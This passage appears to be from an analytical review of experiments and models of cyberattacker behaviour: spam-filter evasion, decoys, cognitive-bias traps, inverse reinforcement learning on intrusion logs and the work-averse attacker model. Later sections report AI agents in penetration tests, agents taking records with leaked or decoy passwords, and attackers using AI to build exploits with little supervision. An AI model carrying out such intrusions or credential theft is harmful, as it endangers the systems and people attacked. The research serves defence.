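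Noise also makes the defender's filter less accurate. Reversing 10% of answers would lower a filter's accuracy from 91% to about 83%, and Ke and colleagues warn designers to balance this loss against the gain in robustness.

### Learning, word coverage and effort

Participants got better at evading the filter over the 20 attempts in both conditions, but they improved faster without noise, and the gap between the conditions grew. Their scores on messages that passed stayed nearly the same, because they were not learning to evade the filter with fewer changes.

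To see how noise interfered with learning, Ke and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the noisy tasks. It estimates how each factor changes the odds that the filter blocks a message (the probability of blocking divided by the probability of passing). Each further attempt multiplied those odds by about 0.68, and each earlier reversal multiplied them by about 1.46, so one reversal cancelled the benefit of roughly one attempt. If the reversal happened on the previous attempt, the odds rose more than twentyfold.

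The effect is likely this large because most reversals helped the participant. If the filter would normally have blocked 90% of the messages, nine in ten reversals let a bad message through, and the participant probably kept building on it. The regression has no term for differences between people, so the direction of its estimates is more reliable than their exact size.

In the regression, a message was also harder to disguise when more of its words were among the filter's 500 features. An increase of ten percentage points in this coverage roughly doubled the odds of blocking. Designers often remove features that add little accuracy on past data, and Ke and colleagues warn that this can make evasion easier. The PDF experiments support this warning, since ordinary feature selection discarded many of the features that attackers could not change. But the email study used only ten original emails,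 which also differed in length and subject, so the evidence on coverage is weaker than the number of submissions suggests.

After two blocked messages in a row, participants spent less time on the next one, while those whose score had just improved spent more time and did better. Ke and colleagues had expected repeated failure to prompt more thought. In the noisy tasks, participants made slightly fewer edits (about 46 per submission instead of 48), and a smaller share of their edits were substitutions. Participants rarely substituted synonyms, which accounted for less than 3% of edits, compared with over 45% for changes of one or two characters.

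The link between failure and effort may partly reflect differences between participants, because a careless participant would both fail more often and spend less time. Since the reversals were random, comparing people who received a false block with people whose similar messages passed would isolate the effect of the feedback.

### A simulated attacker built from the results

Ke and colleagues used their data to build a simulated attacker. For each of the 500 words, a separate classifier predicts whether the attacker will change it in the next submission, based on the last two submissions, the feedback and the person's demographics. Other classifiers predict whether the attacker will replace a deleted word. In cross-validation, the models were over 97% accurate on average.

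That figure is weak evidence, because most features don't change from one submission to the next. If a participant's edits affect 10 of the 500 words, a model that always predicts "no change" is 98% accurate even though it misses every change. Ke and colleagues do not report how such a baseline performed on their data. A more informative measure would be what share of the actual changes the model predicted, and what share of its predicted changes occurred.

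In a harder test, they gave the model the original email and had it generate a series of submissions, each based on its earlier output, and then scored the results.

| Filter | Scoring rule | People | Simulated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Penalises every change | 24.02 | 28.63 |
| No noise | Allows substitutions | 30.06 | 31.61 |
| No noise | Overall | 26.87 | 29.94 |
| 10% noise | Penalises every change | 19.98 | 20.51 |
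| 10% noise | Allows substitutions | 20.58 | 21.08 |
| 10% noise | Overall | 20.29 | 20.75 |

A model that never changed anything would fail this test, as would one whose small errors accumulated over 20 steps. Like people, the simulated attacker also scored lower with noise, even though it was fitted to individual edits and not to scores. This result is better evidence than the 97% because a defender wants to know what will happen when the filter changes.

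However, the model reproduces only the direction of the effects of noise and the scoring rule, and misses the size of each by a wide margin. The simulated attacker lost 9.19 points with noise, about 40% more than the 6.58 that people lost. Without noise, people gained 6.04 points when the scoring rule allowed substitutions, but the simulated attacker gained only 2.98.

The training data also came from the same experiment, with and without noise, so it included people's reactions to a noisy filter. Testing the model on new people would show whether it had learned general habits or those of particular participants. Ke and colleagues do not report whether they kept each person's submissions together when they split the data. If they did not, the demographic inputs could help the model match a test submission to a participant in the training data.

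A new filter would be a more demanding test. The model has one classifier for each of the original 500 words, so a defender could not apply it to a filter with other words without collecting new data. A filter with the same words but a 25% reversal rate would be an easier first step. If the simulated attacker predicted people's scores at that rate before anyone had collected them, a defender would have some reason to use it to choose the amount of noise.

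### Professional attackers and decoys

Unlike the email study, whose participants were not professional attackers, *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes an experiment with more than 130 professional red-teamers. Several Sandia researchers helped design the experiment, in which participants spent two days attacking simulated networks. The experimenters varied whether a network contained decoys (fake computers that exist only to attract intruders) and whether they warned participants about possible deception.

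*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed one full day of attacks by 123 of the participants. Each participant had a separate copy of a network with 50 real computers. For two of the four groups, the network also had 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines did but resisted every attack. EternalBlue, which appears in the table, is a well-known attack on Windows that worked on several of the real machines. The alert totals come from *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* (Ferguson-Walter, 2020), which replayed the recorded traffic through an intrusion detector.

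| Average per participant | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue alerts on real machines | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| All intrusion alerts | 550 | 734 | 973 | 1,138 |

The decoys worked even on participants who had been warned. Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Of the commands aimed at a particular address, 52% went to a decoy, about what random choice would produce, since half of the machines were decoys. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

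Participants who received the warning touched a decoy sooner, after 12 minutes on average compared with 21 minutes for those who did not, and some reported that they had gone looking for the deception. But fewer of them went on to try logging in to a decoy, 11 compared with 22 in the unwarned group. In an earlier pilot, where the warning specifically mentioned decoys, people started more slowly. In a game model, the attacker usually either knows the defence or doesn't, but here the wording of the warning seems to have changed how people behaved.

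People who faced decoys without being warned about them sometimes kept repeating an attack that could not work. Their screens showed 3,015 EternalBlue failure messages in total, against about 1,100 in each of the other groups. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that these participants blamed themselves or their tools. The difference between groups was not statistically significant, and a few stubborn people could account for it. Still, it is a reason to doubt that attackers always reduce their effort after failure, as participants did in the email study. The red-teamers had a whole day, and more reason than the email participants to think that their attack should have worked.

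The increase in intrusion alerts is harder to interpret than the drop in successful attacks. Over half the alerts in the decoy groups came from traffic to decoys, and scanning 100 machines produces more traffic than scanning 50. When Ferguson-Walter divided the alerts by the number of packets sent, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. A defender still benefits from the extra alerts, but they are not evidence that participants became more reckless.

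A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, although some participants blamed a wasted day on traps that did not exist. The 2021 analysis omits most non-significant comparisons for lack of space, and with so many measures, some of the significant results probably arose by chance. The evidence that decoys slow attackers down is consistent across several measures, but fewer measures support an added benefit from the warning.

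### Trying to trigger cognitive biases

If attackers make predictable mistakes, a defender might be able to provoke those mistakes. The GAMBiT project, funded by the US intelligence community's research agency, tested this idea between July 2024 and March 2025. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers who spent two eight-hour days trying to steal files from a simulated company network of about 40 computers.

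The published data include every keystroke and command, network traffic, intrusion alerts, participants' notes, hourly questionnaires about their techniques, and tests of personality, risk-taking and reasoning. Modellers can therefore compare what attackers did with what they said they were trying to do, which is impossible with ordinary logs.

In the first and third experiments, the researchers planted "triggers", each meant to activate a particular bias. The second experiment had no triggers and served as the control. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports how many of 19 participants came across the five most common triggers.

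| Trigger | Intended bias | Encountered it | Interacted with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-protected decoy | Sunk cost: continuing because of effort already spent | 18 | 10 |
| Note containing login details | Loss aversion: giving losses more weight than equal gains | 17 | 12 |
| Altered command that ends the session | Confirmation bias and sunk cost | 14 | 8 |
| Fake administrator accounts | Base-rate neglect: ignoring how common something is | 13 | 9 |
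| Files with eye-catching names | Availability: favouring what comes easily to mind | 10 | 6 |

The results paper reports 22 people in the third experiment, not 20, for a total of 61. Beltz and colleagues found that those who faced triggers made less progress through the network than the control group (p = 0.0495). They aimed 49.5% of their commands at machines on the route to the target, compared with 67.8% in the control group (p = 0.003). They also set off more intrusion alerts on one of the first machines they reached (p = 0.038).

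Participants spent the most time on the fake administrator accounts and the note with login details. The control network had neither, so the comparison can't show how much of that time they would have lost anyway. Even without triggers, participants sent about a third of their commands to machines off the route.

The evidence that the triggers worked through the intended biases is much weaker. People who found the fake administrator accounts did not interact with such accounts significantly more or take longer to gain higher privileges. The altered command did not noticeably increase new login attempts. The password-protected decoy was associated with fewer alerts, not more. Beltz and colleagues say that overlapping triggers are hard to separate in an open-ended exercise like this one.

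Another gap in the design is that the control network contained no planted objects, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a bias from ordinary interest in something that looks useful. For example, an intruder could sensibly try a password found in a note without being biased. A better control would contain equally tempting objects that were not designed around any bias.

The project's definitions of loss aversion also conflict. Its designers expected loss-averse attackers to use the login details in the note, a fast but risky choice, because the slower route would feel like a loss of time. Yet the software that infers biases from behaviour treats loss aversion as a preference for actions with a lower risk of discovery. An attacker who used the login details could therefore count as loss-averse under the first definition but not under the second.

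### Inferring ambiguity aversion from attackers' notes

Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies*, searched the GAMBiT data for another trait, ambiguity aversion, which is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. In the classic example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black, although no single belief about the second urn could justify both preferences.

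Carney and colleagues argue that intruders face this kind of uncertainty all the time. An attacker can often estimate the chance of breaking into a standard Windows server but has little idea of the chance of breaking into a program a company wrote for itself. Earlier models of loss aversion in attackers use the logit rule from quantal response and assume attackers can estimate such probabilities.

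The method first uses a language model to convert participants' notes and network alerts into a timed list of standard attack techniques. A second program then estimates how uncertain each choice was, based on how new the action or target was to the attacker, how complex the technique was and how much its past success had varied. The estimate of the attacker's ambiguity aversion rises when they pick a safer option over one that is more uncertain but potentially more rewarding.

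The program produced 1,583 estimates for 29 participants. The average probability of ambiguity aversion was 0.21, while GAMBiT's existing model gave an average of 0.44 for loss aversion. But 15% of the ambiguity-aversion estimates were above 0.5, and none of the loss-aversion estimates were. Ambiguity-aversion estimates were highest when attackers were exploring the network, and loss-aversion estimates were highest when they were moving between machines.

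These results do not establish that either model is right. Carney and colleagues compared the outputs of two programs with each other, not with an independent measure of the trait or with what participants did next. An estimate above 0.5 is more confident but may be no more accurate. A simpler explanation for choosing a Windows server over a custom program is that the attacker knows more ways to break into Windows.

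Carney and colleagues call the work preliminary and say they set the model's parameters with little guidance from earlier data. They think full validation would require a defender to act on the estimates and see whether attackers respond as predicted. An easier first check would be to have the same participants choose between urns. If the estimates from their notes were not higher for those who avoided the unknown urn, the method would be measuring something else.

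### Ordinary people, small groups and no penalty

Critics object that people on Mechanical Turk are not spammers. Ke and colleagues reply that they could not have recruited enough real spammers, and that experiments on the site often give the same results as laboratory experiments. The second point is a good answer to the charge that online participants are careless, but it doesn't show that spammers behave like the general public. For example, a practised spammer might recognise a noisy filter within a few attempts.

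Ferguson-Walter and colleagues make the same objection to studies of students and online workers, and chose red-teamers as the closest group to real intruders that researchers can test. The GAMBiT results support their concern. Participants who did better in a preliminary skills test got further into the network, and the triggers' effect on where participants aimed their commands differed significantly between the more and less skilled. An effect measured on beginners may therefore be larger or smaller in experts. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues accept that red-teamers also differ from criminals, in ways that nobody has documented well.

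Skilled participants are scarce, which keeps the samples small. For the second and third GAMBiT experiments, 238 people expressed interest, 73 passed the skills test and 42 finished. With 20 people in each group, a standard test would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about a third of the time, so a trigger that appeared to have no effect may have had a moderate one. The control and trigger groups also took part in different months, so any change in the equipment or the recruits over that time could have contributed to the results.

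The most serious limitation for adversary models is that participants faced no penalty for being caught. A blocked email used up one of its writer's 20 attempts. In the Tularosa study, participants read that they should not endanger future operations, but nothing happened when they set off an alert. Ferguson-Walter explains that removing people from the network would have cut data collection short, and that human defenders would have treated each participant differently. Carney and colleagues suspect that they found little ambiguity aversion in GAMBiT because it also lacked consequences, and they propose an experiment that ejects participants who get caught.

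In the two-rate game, the best flagging rate depends directly on how much the attacker loses by being detected. These experiments set that loss close to zero, so they cannot help a defender estimate it. They are more useful for studying learning and attention, such as how a wrong answer affects the next attempt. Deducting even a modest fine from a participant's pay for each alert would begin to make such experiments useful for estimating the loss from detection.

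### AI agents on the same networks

Real attackers now also use AI, and two studies have compared AI with people on the same targets. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, gave ten professionals and several AI agents access to a university network of about 8,000 computers. One version of their own system, ARTEMIS, came second overall, and another version that used a different model came seventh. Most of the other agents either did worse than nearly all the professionals or failed to start. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence of what current agents can do.

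The differences in method between ARTEMIS and the professionals may hold for longer than the scores. When ARTEMIS found several promising targets, it investigated them in parallel, while one of the professionals noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it. The best professionals used each success to get further in, but ARTEMIS tended to report a weakness and move on. It also reported more false successes. Eight of the ten people found a serious flaw that required using a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS did not find it without hints. ARTEMIS did break into an old server that people abandoned because their browsers would not load its page.

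Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, paired 40 people by experience and gave one person in each pair an AI assistant. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical network. Those with the assistant found more valid weaknesses and reached more machines, but they also went outside the permitted targets much more often. The highest individual score went to someone without the assistant. The same assistant working alone never gained a foothold on an internal machine, though this result applies only to one model and one set of tools.

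The most important result for an adversary model may be that people who used the same assistant tended to follow similar attack paths. In the university study, by contrast, the professionals' findings overlapped little, and most of the weaknesses were each found by only one or two people. If many attackers rely on the same AI model, a defender may find them easier to predict as a group. But 50 attacks would then reflect fewer than 50 independent choices, as they do when one group carries out several of them, and a change of AI model could alter all the attacks at once.

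Agents may also react to decoys differently from people. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested small language models on a simulated records service. In both sessions that had decoys alongside a real leaked password, the agent ignored the decoys and used the password to take the records. When Ghifiardi replaced the leaked password with a fake one that raised an alarm, another model used it in 19 of 20 sessions. The red-teamers in the Tularosa study all touched decoys, but they had been asked to explore an entire network, while the agents had one target and a short route to it. The tasks may therefore explain the contrast, rather than any difference between people and machines.

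None of these comparisons varied a detector's settings, so they measure skill at breaking in rather than how people and agents adapt to being caught. The email experiment would be easy to repeat to study adaptation. Researchers could give agents and people the same 20 attempts against the same filter, with and without noise, and see whether a wrong answer from the filter hinders agents as much as it did people.

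## What can logs and exploit records reveal about attackers' preferences?

Researchers set the attackers' goals in an experiment, but real intruders choose their own, and investigators usually have only logs to infer them from. Some researchers infer an attacker's preferences from the steps of a single intrusion. Others assume one preference, that attackers avoid unnecessary work, and check its consequences against millions of recorded attacks.

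### Finding rewards that explain a path

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to find rewards that would make someone's recorded choices sensible. Unlike a revealed-preference test, it assumes that consistent preferences exist and estimates them. The analyst models the attacker's choices as a Markov decision process and specifies every part of it except the rewards: the states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards worth less than immediate ones.

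Suppose an intruder with an ordinary user's account can either leave, which is worth 0, or download a tool. After downloading it, the intruder can leave or use the tool to gain root access (full control of the computer). Let d be the reward for downloading and r the reward for gaining root. With γ = 0.9, downloading is worth d + 0.9r. The table shows three intruders for whom this value is about 2. All three follow the logit rule with a rationality parameter of 1.

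| Intruder | d | r | Chance of downloading | Chance of then gaining root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes downloading for its own sake | 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% |
| Wants root, indifferent to downloading | 0 | 2.2 | 88% | 90% |
| Wants root, dislikes leaving evidence | −1 | 3.3 | 88% | 96% |

Suppose a log shows one intruder who downloaded the tool and gained root. The probability of that path is 44% under the first account of the intruder's preferences, 79% under the second and 85% under the third. The log therefore gives some reason to doubt the first account but almost no basis for choosing between the other two. The difference between those two would matter if root access became available without a download, because only an intruder who fits the third account would have a reason to prefer that route.

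The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls inferring rewards from behaviour an ill-posed problem, because many sets of rewards can produce the same behaviour. Researchers still use inverse reinforcement learning because even an uncertain estimate of what people want may predict their behaviour in new situations. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the method to payment fraud.

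### From audit logs to six preferences

Shinde and Doshi apply the method to intrusions in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They start with audit logs, which record low-level events on a computer, such as a process reading a file or opening a network connection. Their program links these events into a provenance graph, in which each node is a process, file or connection, and each edge is a timestamped event that shows which way information flowed.

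The program then isolates the attack. It starts from something investigators already know is malicious, such as a file, and traces the graph back to the network connection where the attack began, then forward to everything that connection could have affected. To help exclude innocent activity, it tags as untrusted any process that read from the connection, along with the files that process wrote and the processes it started.

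Next, the program searches the graph for small patterns that represent attacker actions. For example, an untrusted process that creates a file counts as downloading a tool, and a privileged process that runs an untrusted file counts as gaining higher privileges. The patterns follow ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The graph makes them easier to find because it places the events that make up one action next to each other, even though they may be far apart in the log.

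The resulting sequence of actions becomes a path through a decision model. The state records whether the attacker is on the computer, with what privileges, whether incriminating files exist, and whether the attacker has contacted a command-and-control server, from which intruders send instructions. The reward for action a in state s is a weighted sum,

R(s, a) = w₁·φ₁(s, a) + … + w₆·φ₆(s, a),

where each φ is 1 if the action expresses a particular preference and 0 if it does not. Each preference corresponds to one action:

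| Preference | Action that expresses it |
|---|---|
| Discoverability | Downloading a tool |
| Attributability | Contacting a command-and-control server |
| Sophistication | Breaking in with root access from the start |
| Impact | Gaining higher privileges |
| Duration | Copying data out |
| Evasion | Deleting evidence |

For a path of T steps, the likelihood of a set of rewards is

P(path | R) = ∏ₜ e^(β·Q*(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σ_b e^(β·Q*(sₜ, b)),

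where the product runs over the steps and the sum over the actions b available at each one. Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the attacker can expect from taking action a and choosing optimally afterwards. This is the logit rule applied at every step, with β in place of the rationality parameter λ. Shinde and Doshi multiply the likelihood by a prior distribution over rewards and search for the weights that maximise the product. They also estimate the weights with a second method, which uses maximum likelihood and does not need a model of how actions change the state.

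### Results from six staged attacks

The logs came from an exercise that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran in April 2018 to test new logging systems. Shinde and Doshi reconstructed four attacks from a system called CADETS and two from one called THEIA. Attributability and discoverability were in the top group of preferences for all six attacks, so the last column of the table lists only the other preferences in that group.

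| Attack | Actions | Rank correlation of the two methods | Learning error, first method | Learning error, second method | Other top preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS-1 | 18 | 0.94 | 1.75 | 1.46 | Evasion, impact, sophistication |
| CADETS-2 | 7 | 0.82 | 3.74 | 6.21 | None |
| CADETS-3 | 55 | 0.94 | 4.18 | 9.61 | Impact, evasion |
| CADETS-4 | 17 | 0.77 | 1.20 | 3.10 | Impact |
| THEIA-1 | 12 | 0.94 | 4.40 | 11.77 | Impact |
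| THEIA-2 | 11 | 0.94 | 3.53 | 10.71 | Evasion, impact |

With six preferences, a correlation of 0.94 means the two orderings match except that two adjacent preferences are swapped. Shinde and Doshi report that the agreement is statistically significant for every attack except CADETS-4, but their p-values appear to come from a standard approximation that is unreliable for so few items. Counting all 720 possible orderings gives p = 0.017 for a correlation of 0.94 and p = 0.058 for CADETS-2, so CADETS-2 would also miss the usual cut-off of 0.05.

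The learning error is the gap between the value of the recorded path and the average value of 1,000 paths simulated from the learned preferences. Shinde and Doshi describe the errors as low but give no baseline, such as the error of an attacker who acts at random. The recorded and simulated paths are both valued using the learned rewards, so a small error doesn't show that those rewards are close to the attacker's. For example, if the method set every reward to zero, every path would have a value of zero and the error would be zero.

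### A checklist gives the same answer

Shinde and Doshi acknowledge that an attacker's true preferences are usually unknown, so they used features associated with each attack's storyline as reference answers. They took the storylines from log analysis and reports on the exercise. The storyline of CADETS-2, for instance, is user-level access followed by contact with a control server, and its reference preferences are attributability and discoverability. The comparison is useful evidence that the program recovered what the attackers did, but it doesn't show that the program identified their true preferences.

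In all six attacks, the top group consists of exactly those preferences whose corresponding action appears in the attack, so an analyst could have produced the same groups from the table of actions, without any learning. The weights also rank preferences within each group, but the reference answers don't, so they can't be used to check that ranking.

The agreement between the two methods does not resolve this, because both used the same paths and the same six definitions. An error in a definition would affect both methods. The definition of duration, for example, depends on copying data out. None of the six attacks included that step, so duration received a low weight every time, even in the attack with 55 actions.

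The model also has difficulty separating means from ends. An intruder may download a tool only to gain root access. As Shinde and Doshi describe their model, however, a download changes only whether incriminating files exist and brings the attacker no closer to root. The model can therefore fit frequent downloads most easily by assigning the attacker a preference for being discovered. This may be why attributability and discoverability ranked so high in all six attacks, although intruders seldom want either.

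The goals assigned to the attackers in the exercise provide a further check. *darpa tc3*, a description of the data by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, divides the attacks into three groups, two of which aimed to steal information. If any of the six attacks belonged to those two groups, the method missed the assigned goal, because it cannot infer a goal that the attacker never reached.

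### One team, several sets of preferences

Shinde and Doshi write that attackers' preferences "tend to be invariant despite their different tools" and could help to identify who carried out an attack. Their data cannot support this claim. In *DARPA Transparent Computing Program Data Release* (Keromytis, 2018), the programme's manager explains that a single team staged the attacks, imitating various real groups, and also wrote the official account of them. The team worked only from about 9 am to 5 pm on weekdays, so that the defenders could monitor their screens, and this schedule limited how far it could act on any preference for staying longer.

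The attackers in CADETS-2, CADETS-3 and CADETS-4 all contacted the same two control servers, which suggests that they represented the same group, yet their inferred preferences differ. Impact and evasion both had negative weights in CADETS-2 and were both in the top group in CADETS-3. Of the two, only impact was in the top group in CADETS-4. The two THEIA attacks also shared a server, but evasion ranked high in only one of them. If a single attacker was behind each set of attacks, that attacker's inferred preferences changed within days. If the attackers were different, no attacker appears twice, so the data can't be used to test whether preferences are stable.

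Keromytis warned that the recorded data were "practically guaranteed to be imperfect" because research prototypes had produced them. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) compared two published lists of attack targets in the CADETS data, one with 12,852 items and the other with 46, without judging which is right. Shinde and Doshi built their own graphs instead of using either list, but anyone who reconstructs an attack from these logs still has to decide what belongs to it.

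### Wanting, being able and knowing

An intruder who never gains root access may not want it, may be unable to get it, or may not know how. Shinde and Doshi say the intruder in CADETS-2 failed to gain higher privileges, but they count the resulting negative weight on impact as a correct inference about the intruder's preferences.

Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, prove that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable in a simpler setting, where an attacker alters the inputs to a linear model. They describe the attacker by knowledge, capability and objective, and show that for any observed attack, if any two of these are fixed, some version of the third makes the attack optimal. On two real datasets, their method found attackers who reproduced the observed attacks perfectly, but its estimates of the attacker's characteristics were further from the truth than its starting guesses.

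Defences built on the inferred attackers still achieved about 90% to 100% of the improvement that Choi and colleagues obtained with the true attacker. A wrong explanation of an attacker's behaviour can therefore be good enough for defending against more of the same attacks. Shinde and Doshi want to identify attackers and predict how they would behave on other computers, which requires a more accurate explanation.

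More varied observations can help. When Choi and colleagues replaced the linear model with a quadratic one, the best attack depended on the input, so each further attack added information. Their method then recovered the attacker's capability and objective almost exactly, but not their knowledge. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 result similarly showed that observing behaviour in environments that work differently enough guarantees useful predictions in a new one, even if the rewards remain uncertain.

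### What evidence of stable preferences would look like

To test whether preferences are stable, researchers would need several attackers who each attack several computers. Every attacker would have the same goal but a free choice of tools, and the computers would differ in which actions were easy. For example, getting root access might require a download on one computer but not on another. The researchers would estimate each attacker's weights separately on two computers, then try to match the two sets without knowing which attacker produced which weights. With 20 attackers, random guessing would match one correctly on average.

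The inferred rewards would also have to identify people better than a simple count of how often each attacker used each action. A harder test would use the weights inferred from each person's actions on the first computer to predict what that person would do on the second. The researchers could also change the assigned goal, because a weight that changes with the goal reflects the task rather than the attacker.

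The GAMBiT data cover two days of attacks by each participant, so an analyst could make a first attempt by fitting the weights to one day and checking them against the other. But each attacker faced the same network on both days, so a match might reflect habits with particular tools.

### Attackers who avoid work

In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) assume that attackers prefer to avoid work and derive what this implies for attackers in general, instead of inferring preferences from each attack. Earlier research had found that web attackers used only about 100 of some 50,000 known vulnerabilities, or software flaws, although much security guidance assumes that attackers will eventually use any they can. Allodi and colleagues explain this finding by the effort needed to build an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Writing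 a reliable exploit takes skill and time, but an attacker can disguise an old one from antivirus software in minutes.

Suppose an exploit works on 10,000 computers at first, and the number halves every 100 days as their owners install updates. A new exploit would bring the number back to 10,000. If the new exploit costs as much as the attacker would earn from 7,500 computers, an attacker who switches as soon as the gain covers the cost will wait 200 days. If it costs as much as the attacker would earn from 2,500 computers, the wait falls to about 42 days, and if it costs nothing, the attacker has no reason to wait.

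Allodi and colleagues derive the waiting time from a fuller model, in which attackers also discount future income. Their formula is

T* = (1/δ) · ln[C/r − (δ/(ρ + δ)) · ΔN],

where C is the cost of the new exploit, r the revenue from each computer, δ the discount rate, ρ the rate at which owners install updates, and ΔN the number of computers that only the new exploit can reach. The wait grows with the cost and shrinks as the new exploit reaches more computers. An attacker who can use anything at any time is the special case in which C is zero.

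Several predictions follow:

- Attackers rarely build a second exploit for a software version that they can already attack, because it would reach no new computers.
- They favour vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit reliably.
- They replace exploits slowly, at intervals of more than 100 days.
- They wait longer when many computers are still open to the old exploit, and less when a new one would reach many others.
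- An exploit that gives more control over each computer needs fewer victims to pay for itself.

The model covers attackers who target large numbers of ordinary computers. It leaves out groups that pursue a few valuable targets, such as the groups DARPA's team imitated.

### Two million observations

The data came from the security company Symantec, which had recorded attacks on more than a million computers over periods of up to three years. Allodi and colleagues could not observe when attackers built new exploits, so they used the time between two attacks on the same computer as a stand-in. The "two million attack signatures" in their subtitle are about 2.3 million observations of such pairs of attacks. The data contained 1,573 different signatures, and they dropped 112 because each could refer to more than one vulnerability.

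Pairs of attacks on the same vulnerability were the most common in every category of software. For about 800 days after an attack, the next one was more likely to target the same vulnerability than a new one. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit.

The model also predicts that pairs involving two vulnerabilities in the same software version should be the rarest. This held for browser plug-ins, but the results for servers were unclear, and office software had no attacks on a second vulnerability. The prediction failed for Internet Explorer, which Allodi and colleagues traced to one pair of flaws in version 7. The public exploit for one flaw was essentially a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so the second exploit took almost no work to build. Without that pair, the Internet Explorer results matched the predicted order.

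They then used regression to relate the number of attacked computers to the delay and to the new vulnerability's characteristics. With controls for the type of victim, all four coefficients had the predicted sign. For example, each additional year between attacks was associated with about 9% fewer attacked computers. An easily exploited new vulnerability was associated with about 37% fewer, as the model implies if an exploit that takes little effort can be worthwhile with fewer victims. With so many observations, even tiny effects are statistically significant, so the signs are more informative than the p-values. The regression explained only about 13% of the variation, and two of the signs were reversed in some versions without the controls.

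### Why this is a stronger test

The data could have contradicted the work-averse model. If attackers had used whatever vulnerabilities were available, second exploits for the same software version would have been common and old exploits would have faded quickly. In contrast, almost any path through Shinde and Doshi's model would have produced weights that agreed with the storyline. Even the Internet Explorer exception gives the work-averse model some support. Allodi and colleagues explained it only afterwards, but they used the cost of an exploit, which was already in the model, and code that anyone can inspect.

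However, some of the results were already known when the predictions were made. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) had used Symantec's records to show that most attacks on each software version exploit one vulnerability and that an exploit lasts about two years. The later article adds a fuller theory and more detailed predictions, but its data come from the same source, which it dates to July 2013. Records from another security company would provide a better test, as Allodi and colleagues suggest.

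Long delays could have other causes. Allodi and colleagues consider that only a few people may be able to write exploits, or that attackers may struggle to find suppliers. They think a shortage of exploit writers is unlikely, because many sellers compete in underground markets. Some malware also spreads by itself for years, so part of the repetition may involve no new decisions. Symantec's record also omits attacks that its products missed, which probably used new exploits more often than the detected attacks did.

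### Are new exploits still expensive?

The model assumes that exploits are expensive to build, and these records predate AI systems that write code. More recent figures appear to show much faster attackers. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Attackers got in through exploits in 32% of intrusions, more than through any other method. The estimated mean time to exploit a vulnerability was −7 days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before a patch was available. The three vulnerabilities that SecurityWeek lists as most often exploited against Mandiant's clients were all first catalogued in 2025.

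These figures are weaker evidence against the work-averse model than they seem. Organisations call Mandiant after serious breaches, so its cases are not a sample of mass attacks. The time to exploit also measures how soon the first attacker uses a vulnerability, not how long other attackers keep using old ones. A few very early attacks can make the mean negative even when most attacks come after the patch. For example, if attackers first exploited nine vulnerabilities three days after their patches and a tenth 97 days before its patch, the mean would be −7 days.

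Attackers who avoid work would be expected to change methods once the old one stops working well, and one of Mandiant's figures fits this model. Email phishing fell from 22% of intrusions in 2022 to 6% in 2025. Kutscher attributes the decline to better automated filters and says that attackers turned instead to phone calls, which accounted for 11%.

Direct evidence about AI and the cost of exploits is more recent. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw unknown to the software's maker. It was the first zero-day exploit that the group believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it for mass exploitation. It bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, but only for an attacker who already had a valid password. The group inferred the use of AI from the code,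 which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The group told the software's maker about the flaw, which may have prevented the attack. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own errors probably also hindered the attack.

The same report describes how APT45, a North Korean group, sent an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. The report also describes a suspected Chinese group that used AI agents to look for and confirm vulnerabilities at a Japanese technology company with little human supervision.

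These reports are good evidence that some attackers now use AI for work that requires a lot of effort under the model. They do not show how much that effort has fallen, or whether mass attackers have changed their habits. Kutscher did not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches, and traced most successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. That assessment covers 2025, the year before the AI-built exploit came to light.

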